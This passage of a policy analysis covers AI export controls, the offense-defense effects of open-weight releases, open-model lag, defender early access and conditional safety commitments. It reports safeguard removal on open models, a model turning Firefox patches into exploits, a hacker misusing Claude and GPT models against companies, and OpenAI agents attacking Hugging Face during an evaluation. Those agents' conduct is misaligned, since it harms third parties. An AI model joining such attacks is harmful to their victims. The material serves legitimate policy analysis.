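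American manufacturers lost business partly because of the controls and partly because demand for satellites fell after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000. AI chips are also harder to replace than satellite parts. Europe already had a capable satellite industry, while nobody outside Nvidia's supply chain can yet offer comparable chips in similar numbers. A quick move away from American chips is therefore unlikely, though the incentive has grown. The November 2026 rule requires licenses for chips going to five countries that are not American adversaries, and Technopolis News says Nvidia risks losing customers in four of them.

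On October 16, 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed its own restrictions on exports of 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them over the internet. It exempts technology that is already public and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

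The timing suggests a response to American policy, but the ministry says one of its aims is to prevent misuse, and China had already restricted exports of some algorithms in 2020. The draft is clearer evidence of Beijing's options than of its motives. As written, it would leave published Chinese models available to everyone, but Beijing could use the licensing system to delay or refuse the release of new ones. If it did, foreign companies that adopted Chinese models to avoid depending on Washington would keep the versions they had but need another source for anything better.

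## Estimating what open release does to offense and defense

A supplier cannot take back model weights once it has published them, so customers and attackers both keep access even if the supplier changes its mind. To judge an open release, an adviser has to estimate how far it reduces the resources attackers and defenders each need, and how long each will take to make use of it.

### What attackers and defenders gain

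A company that sells access to a closed model can monitor its use, ban customers, strengthen its safeguards and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these options permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Users can remove an open model's safeguards, and some models start with weak ones. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of the tests, but failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models. Anthropic published the study and competes with Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result when it tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, which refused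 none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

Open models can be much cheaper to run. AISI compared pairs of models at advertised prices, on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for the open model GLM-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is also open.

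Open release gives defenders the same cheap model that attackers get. Defenders can adapt it, run it on their own computers, and keep using it whatever its developer does later. Researchers can also examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require.

Independence from suppliers proved useful in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with closed models, but their safeguards could not tell a victim from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face defends agentic AI attack with Z.ai's GLM 5.2* quotes the company as saying that it ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure instead, which also kept sensitive data in-house.

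### What cheaper attempts do to defenders

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and defenders block 99% of them, so ten succeed. If each attempt then costs a tenth as much and attackers spend the same amount, they make 10,000 attempts, and 100 succeed at the same block rate. To keep the number at ten, defenders would have to block 99.9%.

In general:

breaches = (attackers' spending ÷ cost per attempt) × share not blocked

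Blocking 99.9% of attacks instead of 99% requires defenders to eliminate nine out of ten of their remaining failures. If the model were an attacker's only cost, an attacker who switched from Claude Opus 4.6 to GLM-5.2 would force defenders to block 99.6%, and one who switched from Claude Opus 4.5 to DeepSeek V4 Pro would force them to block 99.98%. Real attackers have other costs, such as choosing victims and turning stolen access into money, so the total cost of an attack falls by less. But they may spend more in total once attacks become more profitable.

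Defenders can stop many attempts with a single fix. If one flaw accounts for half of all breaches, fixing it prevents those breaches however many attempts attackers make. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models an arms race between attackers and defenders and draws a similar distinction between removing a dangerous capability from a system, which keeps working as attackers improve, and detection, which loses its value unless defenders keep improving it. The case for spending on permanent fixes is therefore stronger when attackers can easily make many attempts.

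### Why the order matters

An attacker needs only one opening, but a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it breaks nothing else, and get it installed everywhere. Using AI to search for flaws shortens only the first of these steps. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, argues that defenders will stay slower because they must turn each discovery into a safe change while keeping their systems running.

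Suppose a new model lets attackers find and exploit a flaw in ten days. With the same model, defenders need 30 days to find and fix it, and another 60 days to get the fix to users. The length of time for which users are exposed depends on who gets the model first:

| Defenders' head start | Time users are exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 80 days |
| 30 days | 50 days |
| 80 days or more | None |

Publishing a fix can also prompt attackers to start work on an exploit, because the fix reveals that there was a flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases for about $1,000 each.

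Each attack took 12 to 48 hours to develop, according to a Russian summary of the experiment, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The same approach failed against Chrome after about $100,000 was spent on it, though a stronger model might succeed. All the attacks relied on a flaw that Firefox's developers fixed in a release on October 27, after Epoch AI told them about it.

In the example with the 60-day delivery time, attackers could use the published fix for almost two months. A stronger model helps defenders write fixes sooner, but they also need to deliver the fixes sooner.

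People who disagree about open release often have different defenders in mind. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos replies that a criminal group can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument fits a company that runs its own software and can update it within hours, but it is much weaker for a hospital whose equipment depends on several suppliers.

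### A model of the contest

Bono's model makes it possible to separate the effects of an open release on the two sides. An attacker chooses how intensively to use AI, *a*, and a defender chooses *d*. The probability of a breach is:

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)]

- q₀ is the probability of a breach if neither side uses AI.
- h(a) is how much AI strengthens the attack. It starts at 1 and rises with *a*, but each addition helps less.
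- δ(a) is how effective each unit of defensive AI is. It starts at δ₀ and falls as the attacker uses AI to get around the defense. This fall is the "adversarial discount" of the title.
- s is how much information the defender can collect and use about what is happening on its systems.

The arms race ratio, *R*, divides the increase in the probability of a breach from one more unit of attack by the decrease from one more unit of defense. Below 1, the next unit helps the defender more. Before either side invests:

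R₀ = α/(δ₀s)

Here α is the slope of h(a) at zero, which is the rate at which AI first strengthens the attack. If α is 0.5 and δ₀s is 1, the ratio is 0.5, so the first unit of defense has twice the effect of the first unit of attack. Better attacking models raise the ratio, while better defensive tools and better information lower it.

#### How the ratio changes as both sides invest

Once both sides have invested, the ratio has two parts:

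R = h′(a)(1 + δ(a)ds)/(h(a)δ(a)s) + |δ′(a)|d/δ(a)

(The mark ′ means the slope of a function.) The first part comes from making attacks stronger, and the second from weakening defenses already in place. The second part is zero if the defender has not invested, because there is nothing to weaken. Both parts grow with *d*, so a defender's spending makes further attack investment relatively more effective.

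To see the size of this effect, let h(a) = √(1 + a), δ(a) = 1/(1 + a), s = 1 and q₀ = 10%. These invented values keep the starting ratio at 0.5 and simplify the formula to R = 0.5 + 1.5d/(1 + a).

| Defender's investment | Attacker's investment | Ratio | Probability of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 10% |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.25 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | 11.3% |

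The ratio describes only the effect of the next unit of investment, so a high ratio does not mean that defense has failed. When only the defender invests, the ratio quadruples but the risk of a breach almost halves. Attack investment lowers the ratio in this example because the attacker's returns diminish too. If both sides invest three units, the defender ends up slightly less safe than if neither side had used AI, despite the investment by both.

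Bono proves that if the race has a single equilibrium, gradual adjustment leads there from any starting point. A defender that invests late suffers more breaches on the way but ends up in the same position. The model has not been fitted to data, so it cannot show who is ahead today.

#### Where open release enters the model

Bono cites open models as one reason attackers now pay so little to use AI. But defenders can use the same models, and *R* compares units of AI rather than dollars. The ratio of defender to attacker spending is *R* times the defender's cost per unit, divided by the attacker's.

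If a release halves both sides' costs, the result is unchanged. If defenders already had a good closed model and the release halves only the attacker's cost, the result doubles. An adviser should therefore ask who lacked access before the release. The release helps attackers more if defenders already had good models, but it may help defenders more if safeguards or prices had denied them access, as happened to Hugging Face in July.

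#### Several entry points

Large organizations have many entry points to defend and limited staff to investigate warnings. Suppose they divide their attention equally among N entry points. The starting ratio becomes:

R₀ = αN/(δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)])

The symbol γ measures how far information from one entry point helps to protect the others, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). With ten entry points and the earlier values, the ratio is 5 if γ is 0, about 0.9 if γ is one half, and 0.5 if γ is 1. Sharing warnings between entry points can therefore cancel the attacker's advantage from having more places to try.

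The same logic suggests that organizations should share warnings with each other. Bono argues that they will share too little, because each pays for its own contribution while most of the benefit goes to others. They may also spend too much on private defenses that only divert the attacker to other targets. Bono does not derive these conclusions formally. If they are right, a government that allows open release could offset some of the added risk by paying for a shared warning system.

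### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag between closed and open models limits how long defenders can have a capability before everyone does. Estimates of this lag depend on what the evaluator measures:

- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index of general capability.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.
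- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares scores on an index of cyber capability.
- *How far behind are open models?* separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

| Source | Capability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
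| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

An adviser concerned with hacking should use the cyber figures, which are longer than most of the general ones. Private tests are also better evidence than public ones, because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen.

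The lag is not clearly growing or shrinking. AISI found that the cyber lag had narrowed from 6–10 months through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average general lag of three months in October 2025 and a slightly longer average for 2026.

The lag also changes between releases. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Estimates based on public releases therefore understate how far open models trail the strongest existing models.

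#### What one more release adds

A new open model helps attackers only if it offers something that existing open models do not. On Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier when it was released on December 1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was already stronger. Ergo gave customers an American alternative but probably added little to what attackers could do. GLM-5.3's release mattered more because it led open models in cyber capability.

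A decision to withhold a model should likewise be judged against what others will publish. If a rival will release an equally capable model in five months, withholding provides five months of protection, which can be valuable only if someone uses the time.

Wide availability comes gradually because the largest open models need expensive servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips matched the frontier within about a year. Attackers who cannot afford servers, or who don't want to rent them from a company that might notice what they are doing, may have to wait for these smaller models.

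### What open weights added to attacks in 2026

The best recent evidence on real attacks comes from *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) reported on November 24 that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or with closed models they accessed through illegal resellers.

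The agency found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses attackers used were new. Good security practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

In the blocking example, security practices that stopped nine out of ten otherwise successful attacks would fully offset a tenfold fall in the cost of attempts. This is encouraging for an organization that can still improve its security, but less so for a whole country, because many organizations have known about these practices for years without adopting them.

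On November 3, the agency had said that experts did not yet see a rise in exploitation to match the surge in flaws software companies were finding. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux project alone had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the previous month. Both statements can be true if attackers have mostly used AI to exploit familiar weaknesses more often. So far, defenders may have gained more from using AI to find new flaws, and attackers more from using it for routine work.

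#### What closed models already allowed

Closed models were enough for some serious attacks. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker with little skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies. The attack on Hugging Face also came from closed models, during what OpenAI (2026) calls a model evaluation.

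Uren thinks the same hacker could now do as well with an open model. If so, open weights added little to what this hacker could achieve, but they would have removed the developer's chance to notice the attack and cut off access. They would probably also have made the attack cheaper.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of the recent rise is due to open weights. The British agency's account does not divide the attacks between open models and resold access. Closed developers' records cannot fill the gap because they cover only misuse of the developers' own models, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out about Anthropic's data. The rise began the month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3, but automated hacking software was spreading at the same time.

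Even a complete count of attacks that used open models would overstate their effect. Suppose 60 out of 100 attacks used open models, but half of those would otherwise have been carried out using resold access to closed models. Open weights would then account for 30 additional attacks. Similarly, a crackdown on resellers would prevent fewer attacks than it appeared to, since some of their customers would switch to open models.

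### Openness and the lead

Openness also affects how hard developers race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom argued that sharing code and scientific results could tighten competition as advanced AI approaches. A developer with close rivals might lose the race if it used any safety measure that took time or made its AI less capable. In the model Bostrom developed with Armstrong and Shulman, the leader also becomes less careful as the follower catches up.

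Bostrom expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial, and thought that openness about safety methods and developers' goals was plausibly good in the long run too. A company can therefore accept his argument about races, publish its safety research, and keep its weights secret.

His concern applies most directly to a leader that publishes its own best model, but in 2026 the leading American companies keep theirs closed. When followers release their models openly, other developers can start from a model that is only months behind the leader's, so more competitors can stay within reach, although the release does not immediately bring the followers themselves closer to the leader. A slowdown then becomes harder to negotiate, because more developers have to agree to it.

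The main argument for openness is that it prevents a few companies from controlling a technology that everyone depends on. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, compares AI with the early web, where it believes an open community stopped one company from controlling access. Its examples include a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model and published its weights, data and code. These projects serve people whom a large company might ignore, and they do not need its permission.

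Open weights spread control over existing models more than control over AI as a whole. A company with far more chips can run more copies of the same model and train its successor sooner. Open weights also offer less protection when progress is fast. Mozilla estimates that open models' lag of 4.4 months lets closed models handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If progress became twice as fast and the lag stayed at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about three.

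Openness is therefore least effective against concentrated power in a fast takeoff, when a short lead matters most. It could still help if open developers also sped up and narrowed the gap, but the leader would then have less time for safety, which was Bostrom's concern. An adviser has to judge whether a reckless race or a dominant winner is the greater danger. Older open models may be good enough for narrower purposes, such as working in local languages or analyzing an attack privately, and releasing them does little to shorten anyone's lead.

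### Giving strong models to defenders first

Developers can also use the lag by giving defenders a strong model before attackers have anything similar. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own, to trusted defenders in Project Glasswing. OpenAI runs a program called Daybreak, and in June it announced Patch the Planet, an effort with the security firm Trail of Bits to protect open-source software.

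Participants in Glasswing found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. This figure counts discoveries, which protect nobody until users install the fixes. Software companies are fixing more flaws than before, sometimes hundreds in a single update. But they use AI tools from many sources, so these programs cannot be the only cause of the increase.

#### How long the head start lasted

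Anthropic's account implies a head start of about five months. The company announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and on September 29 Fasano and colleagues wrote that similarly capable models had arrived, citing GLM-5.3. Z.ai had released that model in August, so the head start may have been closer to four months.

Barry's estimate suggests the advantage may have lasted longer for the hardest attacks. If GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind when it came out, it matched the closed models of January or February, before Claude Mythos Preview existed. AISI had also warned in July that the existing lag was a poor predictor of whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in cyber capability that closed models made in April.

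A head start of four or five months would be more than enough in the earlier example, where defenders needed 90 days, but too short for equipment whose owners update it once a year. Uren thinks efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed, and that governments should concentrate on improving security. Even if that is right, delay is still useful because improving security takes time.

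#### Who was left out

Developers give early access to organizations they know and trust. This makes sense for companies that maintain widely used software, since one fix can protect millions of customers. But in July, Hugging Face, an important company, was under attack and still could not get help from closed models. A faster way to verify victims and incident responders would have reduced its need for an open model.

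Smaller organizations may lack the staff to use a strong model even if they have access to one. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* explains that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defenses are not yet mature enough to rely on. A small hospital would probably gain more from automatic updates and help with basic security than from early access to a frontier model.

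Governments may also get less warning of open releases. The voluntary American framework for reviewing new models did not cover open ones as of August, according to The Next Web. Officials who review only closed models may know what attackers will be able to do in a few months, but not when an open developer will release the model that makes it possible.

#### Whether early access undermines itself

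Early access for defenders can make itself unnecessary, because releasing a model more widely becomes less dangerous once defenders have fixed the flaws it can find and users have installed the fixes. The strategy fails if attackers get a comparable model before most of this work is done. It can then make matters worse for a time, because the many newly published fixes reveal flaws that attackers can exploit on systems that have not been updated.

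A developer should therefore measure progress by the share of serious flaws that users are protected against, and plan for the earliest date a comparable open model might appear. If defenders had fixed 9,000 of Glasswing's 10,000 flaws on users' systems by August, attackers using GLM-5.3 would have had relatively little left to find, whereas fixing only 1,000 would have wasted most of the head start.

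## Choosing a strategy and deciding in advance when to change it

A government or company usually has to choose a strategy before it knows how its rivals will respond. An adviser can still rank the options by listing the regimes each strategy might produce, estimating the probability of each regime, and averaging how well the strategy would do in them, weighted by those probabilities. The strategy with the best average ranks first, even if another would suit today's regime better.

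Official planning exercises don't always include the effects of the planner's own decisions. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five possible futures for testing policies and leaves out any policy intervention by the British government. This is reasonable for a country with little influence over how fast frontier AI develops. An American or Chinese planner who did the same would be treating as fixed the conditions that their own decisions might change most.

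### When nobody knows how the rival will respond

In the earlier example with invented figures, slowing down carries a 10% risk of catastrophe if the lead is long and 40% if it is short, while racing with a short lead carries 30%. Suppose the country is confident that racing would leave its lead short, but doesn't know whether slowing would keep it long. Let p be the probability that it would. Then:

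risk from slowing = 10% × p + 40% × (1 − p)

This is lower than the 30% from racing when p is above one third.

The country can do better by slowing down on trial and going back to racing if the rival doesn't respond. If a failed trial raises the risk from 30% to 32%, because the country has lost some of its lead, the overall risk is 10% × p + 32% × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival responds. The trial is better than racing when p is above one eleventh, or about 9%.

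| Chance that slowing keeps the lead long | Race | Slow down permanently | Slow down on trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 38.5% | 30.9% |
| 20% | 30% | 34% | 27.6% |
| 50% | 30% | 25% | 21% |
| 90% | 30% | 13% | 12.2% |

The case for a trial weakens as the loss from failure grows. If a failed trial loses five points, p has to be above one fifth. If it loses ten, the trial has no advantage over a permanent slowdown.

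These figures also hold only if the country reads its rival correctly. If it has a 20% chance of misreading it, it will sometimes abandon a trial that was working and sometimes continue one that has failed, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 19%.

Making a slowdown reversible may also change how the rival responds. The rival might hold back because it knows that the leader will otherwise race, or it might treat a trial slowdown as a brief chance to catch up. If a permanent slowdown has a 60% chance of keeping the lead long, its risk is 22%, and a trial matches this only if it has at least a 45% chance of keeping the lead long. A government that could get a binding agreement shouldn't assume that a reversible measure is better.

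#### Are the effects too uncertain to use?

Nobody can measure p, but advisers who leave it out are still guessing, because they are assuming that the rival won't respond. An adviser only needs to know which side of the threshold p is on. If reasonable estimates run from 15% to 60%, the adviser can't tell whether a permanent slowdown is better than racing, but a trial slowdown is better than racing at every estimate in that range.

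If advisers can't agree even on a range, they can compare regrets. A choice's regret is how much more risk it carries than the choice that turns out to be best. Racing has a regret of 20 points if the rival would have responded to a slowdown. A permanent slowdown has a regret of ten points if the rival doesn't respond, and a trial has a regret of two. A cautious adviser might choose the trial because its worst regret is the smallest. But this method ignores probabilities, so an adviser using it would choose the trial even if p were only 1%.

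#### Is one actor's effect too small to matter?

Matching a strategy to present conditions works well when the choice of strategy has little effect on those conditions. Suppose an actor's choice only shifts the odds of a long lead, and the earlier figure of 20% for racing with a long lead still applies. An actor with no influence on the odds should slow down if the chance of a long lead is above 50%. If slowing raises that chance by two points, the actor should slow down when the chance under racing is above 47%, so ignoring the influence gives the wrong answer only between 47% and 50%. For a government that can shift the odds by 20 points, the threshold falls to 20%, and ignoring its influence could be a serious mistake.

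A single company may have less influence over its country's lead than its position suggests. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the second American company is one month behind the first and keeps going, a pause by the first can shorten the American lead over China by at most a month, however long the pause lasts. The first company may have more effect by setting an example or persuading the government to act.

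### What makes a trial reversible

A country can reverse a slowdown if it keeps the means to speed up again and learns the result before its rival catches up. A cap on research compute leaves the chips and most of the staff in place, so a company can move chips back to research within weeks. Canceling data centers or dismissing research teams would make the slowdown much harder to reverse.

The time available also limits a trial. In August, AI Futures Project put the American lead at about four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because China would have less to distill and copy. A three-month halt would use up roughly a quarter of that year. If the Chinese government needed six months to debate its response and act on it, a three-month trial would end before there was a response to observe.

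Small steps reduce the harm from mistakes. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to be acceptable even if all the work turned out to advance capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the work was mostly improving safety, then raise the minimum to perhaps 25%. They could lower it later, but could not withdraw research already published.

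For the same reason, open release is a poor candidate for a trial. Before release, a developer can learn something by offering access through its own servers, which it can withdraw, but this won't show what people would do after removing the safeguards.

A rival's crash program is also hard to undo. By the time the leader regrets provoking it, the rival has hired researchers, built factories and created agencies that want to keep their budgets. The United States kept adding warheads to its missiles after a treaty had strictly limited the Soviet missile defenses that helped to justify the additional warheads.

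The order in which a country tries racing and slowing down therefore matters. A country that slows down first and gets no response can still race, and will be only slightly worse off for having waited. A country that races first may learn too late that its rival would have responded to restraint. If the rival's new program will now continue regardless, slowing down carries the 40% risk instead of the 10% risk. This argument is weaker if the rival is already racing as hard as it can, because racing would then provoke little further response.

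### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research before negotiating with China, partly to show that it is serious. Under this plan, it would resume only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race. Even then, it would go as slowly as it can without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means.

Opponents of domestic limits often want China to agree to the same limits before the United States adopts any. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads AI Futures Project, now thinks a deal with China is more likely if the United States has already put a good version of it into practice. In an August interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo expressed possible regret that in *AI 2040*, the group's recommended scenario, almost nothing important happens in the United States until the two countries make a deal.

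The United States could start a pause without conditions and bargain with China over how long it continues. China would see that the offer was real, and would still have a reason to give something in return for extending it. This answers the usual worry that going first gives away something China might have traded for.

The proposal's weak point is the phrase "if the talks fail". Talks can continue for years without either succeeding or failing, and a country that is catching up gains from every extra month. If China needs a year to catch up, nine months of inconclusive talks would leave the United States only three months ahead. The plan needs deadlines. For example, the United States might resume research if China has not admitted inspectors by the third month.

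How much the talks matter depends on how much time safety requires. If a year or so is enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States can probably gain that time alone, and China's response matters less. If safety takes many years, as Lifland expects, the outcome depends on the agreement, and it is worth giving up more for a trial that improves the agreement's chances.

Kokotajlo recommends testing any such plan by "scenario scrutiny", which means writing out month by month what each side would do. The exercise reveals steps nobody has planned, such as what to do when talks neither succeed nor fail, but it can't show which response is most likely.

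### Promises that depend on what rivals do

A developer can promise restraint unconditionally or only while its competitors show restraint too, and Anthropic has tried both. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

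Anthropic replaced that promise on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member contrasted the new, more flexible approach with tying the company to the mast. But being tied to the mast helped Ulysses because he could not free himself when he wanted to.

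The new policy makes three promises that depend on competitors:

| Situation | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can |
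| A competitor has much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The promise to delay while in the lead lapses once the delay has used up the lead. This does no harm if the safety work is finished by then. The promise to match careful competitors lapses if even one competitor is careless. If each of three competitors has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

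Neither promise applies to a close race against a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic changed the policy to prepare for. The company also has to delay only if there is clear or strong evidence, so it can continue when competitors are secretive. A promise to delay unless there was strong evidence of a careless competitor would instead make the company delay when competitors are secretive, but it would also burden the company more.

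Anthropic's policy commits the company to delay in two situations, so Mowshowitz goes too far in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* in writing that what remains is "no commitments, only statements of intent". But the company can rewrite those commitments. By July 8, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had been revised four more times, although it still had an appendix of commitments related to competitors. One participant in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy massive. Rivals and regulators who relied on the old promise learned that the company might drop it before it was ever tested.

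Anthropic later acted more cautiously than its written promises required. In November it delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, although no competitor had agreed to do the same. Anthropic could therefore still act alone after abandoning the pledge, but competitors can't plan around a delay that no rule required. They could rely more on a law or a contract with penalties.

Conditional promises can support each other if developers can verify them. But if two companies each promise to hold back only while the other does, they can keep their promises by both holding back or by both racing. Which outcome occurs may depend on what each company expects, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An agreed starting date can help, because neither company has to wait for the other to go first.

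A condition can also be too complicated to enforce. In August, the AI Futures Project thought a ceiling on each company's monthly risk would be the best rule if run well, since it would slow companies only when slowing made them safer. But assessors would have to judge that risk, and companies would pressure them. By December, Lifland preferred a cap on research compute to rules that block a model until its safety measures catch up. A cap is cruder, but a rival can predict what it requires.

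### Paying for safety without slowing down

A developer can also make AI safer without changing when new capabilities arrive, by giving safety research some of the compute it would have used to serve customers. This is useful when nobody can predict how rivals would respond to a slowdown, because there is no slowdown for them to exploit.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. As in Gan's model of racing companies, takeoff at full speed lasts 18 months and has a 75% probability of catastrophe. A regulator limits how much service customers may lose. In the main case, customers lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during takeoff, or about two months' worth.

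If the company moves a constant share of compute from customers to safety research, that research rises to almost 15% of the total and the probability of catastrophe falls to 58%. If it concentrates the extra safety work early, the probability falls to 51% with the same loss to customers. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of compute in safety research and returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. Early discoveries reduce all the later danger, and customers lose less at first because the company has fewer chips and weaker models. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

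Every capability still arrives on its original date. To reduce the risk much further, however, the company has to slow its capabilities research as well. The next table gives the probability of catastrophe under the best rules Gan found:

| Services customers give up | All extra compute comes from customers | Some can come from research, and customers can later use the research chips | Some can come from research, but customers can't use those chips |
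|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51% | 51% | 50% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% | 28% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% | 15% |

The last two columns differ in what happens to the company's research chips when takeoff ends and it no longer needs them. If the chips can serve customers immediately, customers lose more from a delay, so slowing research is a less attractive way to improve safety.

Some of the compute should also come from research if research already uses more than about 64% of the total, because losing one percentage point from such a large share hardly slows it. Research at Anthropic may be above this level, based on the company's accounts. Serving paying customers took at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Because this includes free users, research alone could still be below 64%.

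These results depend on a judgment that a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, which would require safety research to be very productive. Gan also takes the supply of compute as given, because companies commit to most of it years ahead. Over a longer period, a company that served fewer customers would have less money for chips and might lose part of its lead.

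To see how much this uncertainty matters, Gan chose fixed rules by the regret method and tested them on 13 versions of how safety research might work. In the ten versions where safety research does not also advance capabilities, the fixed rule came within 0.15 percentage points of the best of the rules compared. In the other three, regret reached 5.9 points when customers could use the freed chips. If safety research does advance capabilities, this strategy also speeds up takeoff, so a regulator should check whether it does before relying on the strategy.

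### What to monitor

An adviser who recommends a trial or a conditional promise has to say which indicators people should watch. Some change soon after a rival or company changes its plans, while others take months to change but are better evidence of the regime.

| What is changing | Early indicators | Later confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Rival's chip supply, data centers and hiring | Gap in months on private tests |
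| Takeoff speed | Share of compute used for research, and how much AI adds to researchers' output | Doubling time of time horizons |
| Offense–defense balance | Cost of an attempted attack, and time taken to install fixes | Successful attacks, counted separately for strong and weak defenders |
| Rival's intentions | Budgets, new laws and access for inspectors | Pace of the rival's training runs |

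#### Separating the strategy's effect from the trend

Before a policy starts, advisers should write down how they expect each indicator to change without it. Suppose a seven-month lead has been growing by one month every half year. Six months into a slowdown, the lead has fallen to six months, which is one month less than at the start but two months less than the eight expected from the trend. Without a written forecast, supporters of the slowdown could cite the one-month loss and opponents the two-month loss.

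The effect of a small policy on the lead will be too small to see. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait before using new models for research would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The measured gap between American and Chinese models has varied by much more than that. It would be better to check the steps between the policy and its effect on the lead, such as whether the company actually used older models for research and whether competitors changed their own rules.

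Comparing rivals can also help explain a change in the gap. If Chinese labs that rely heavily on American models slow down more than labs that don't, a likely cause is that they have less to copy. If they all slow down equally, a chip shortage is more plausible. The comparison works best when governments and companies don't change several policies at once. In November 2026 the United States extended its chip controls to data centers abroad while Anthropic was delaying a training run, so a change in the gap next year could have at least two American causes.

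#### How unreleased models delay the signal

Public tests miss models that developers have not yet released. The gap that outsiders see is:

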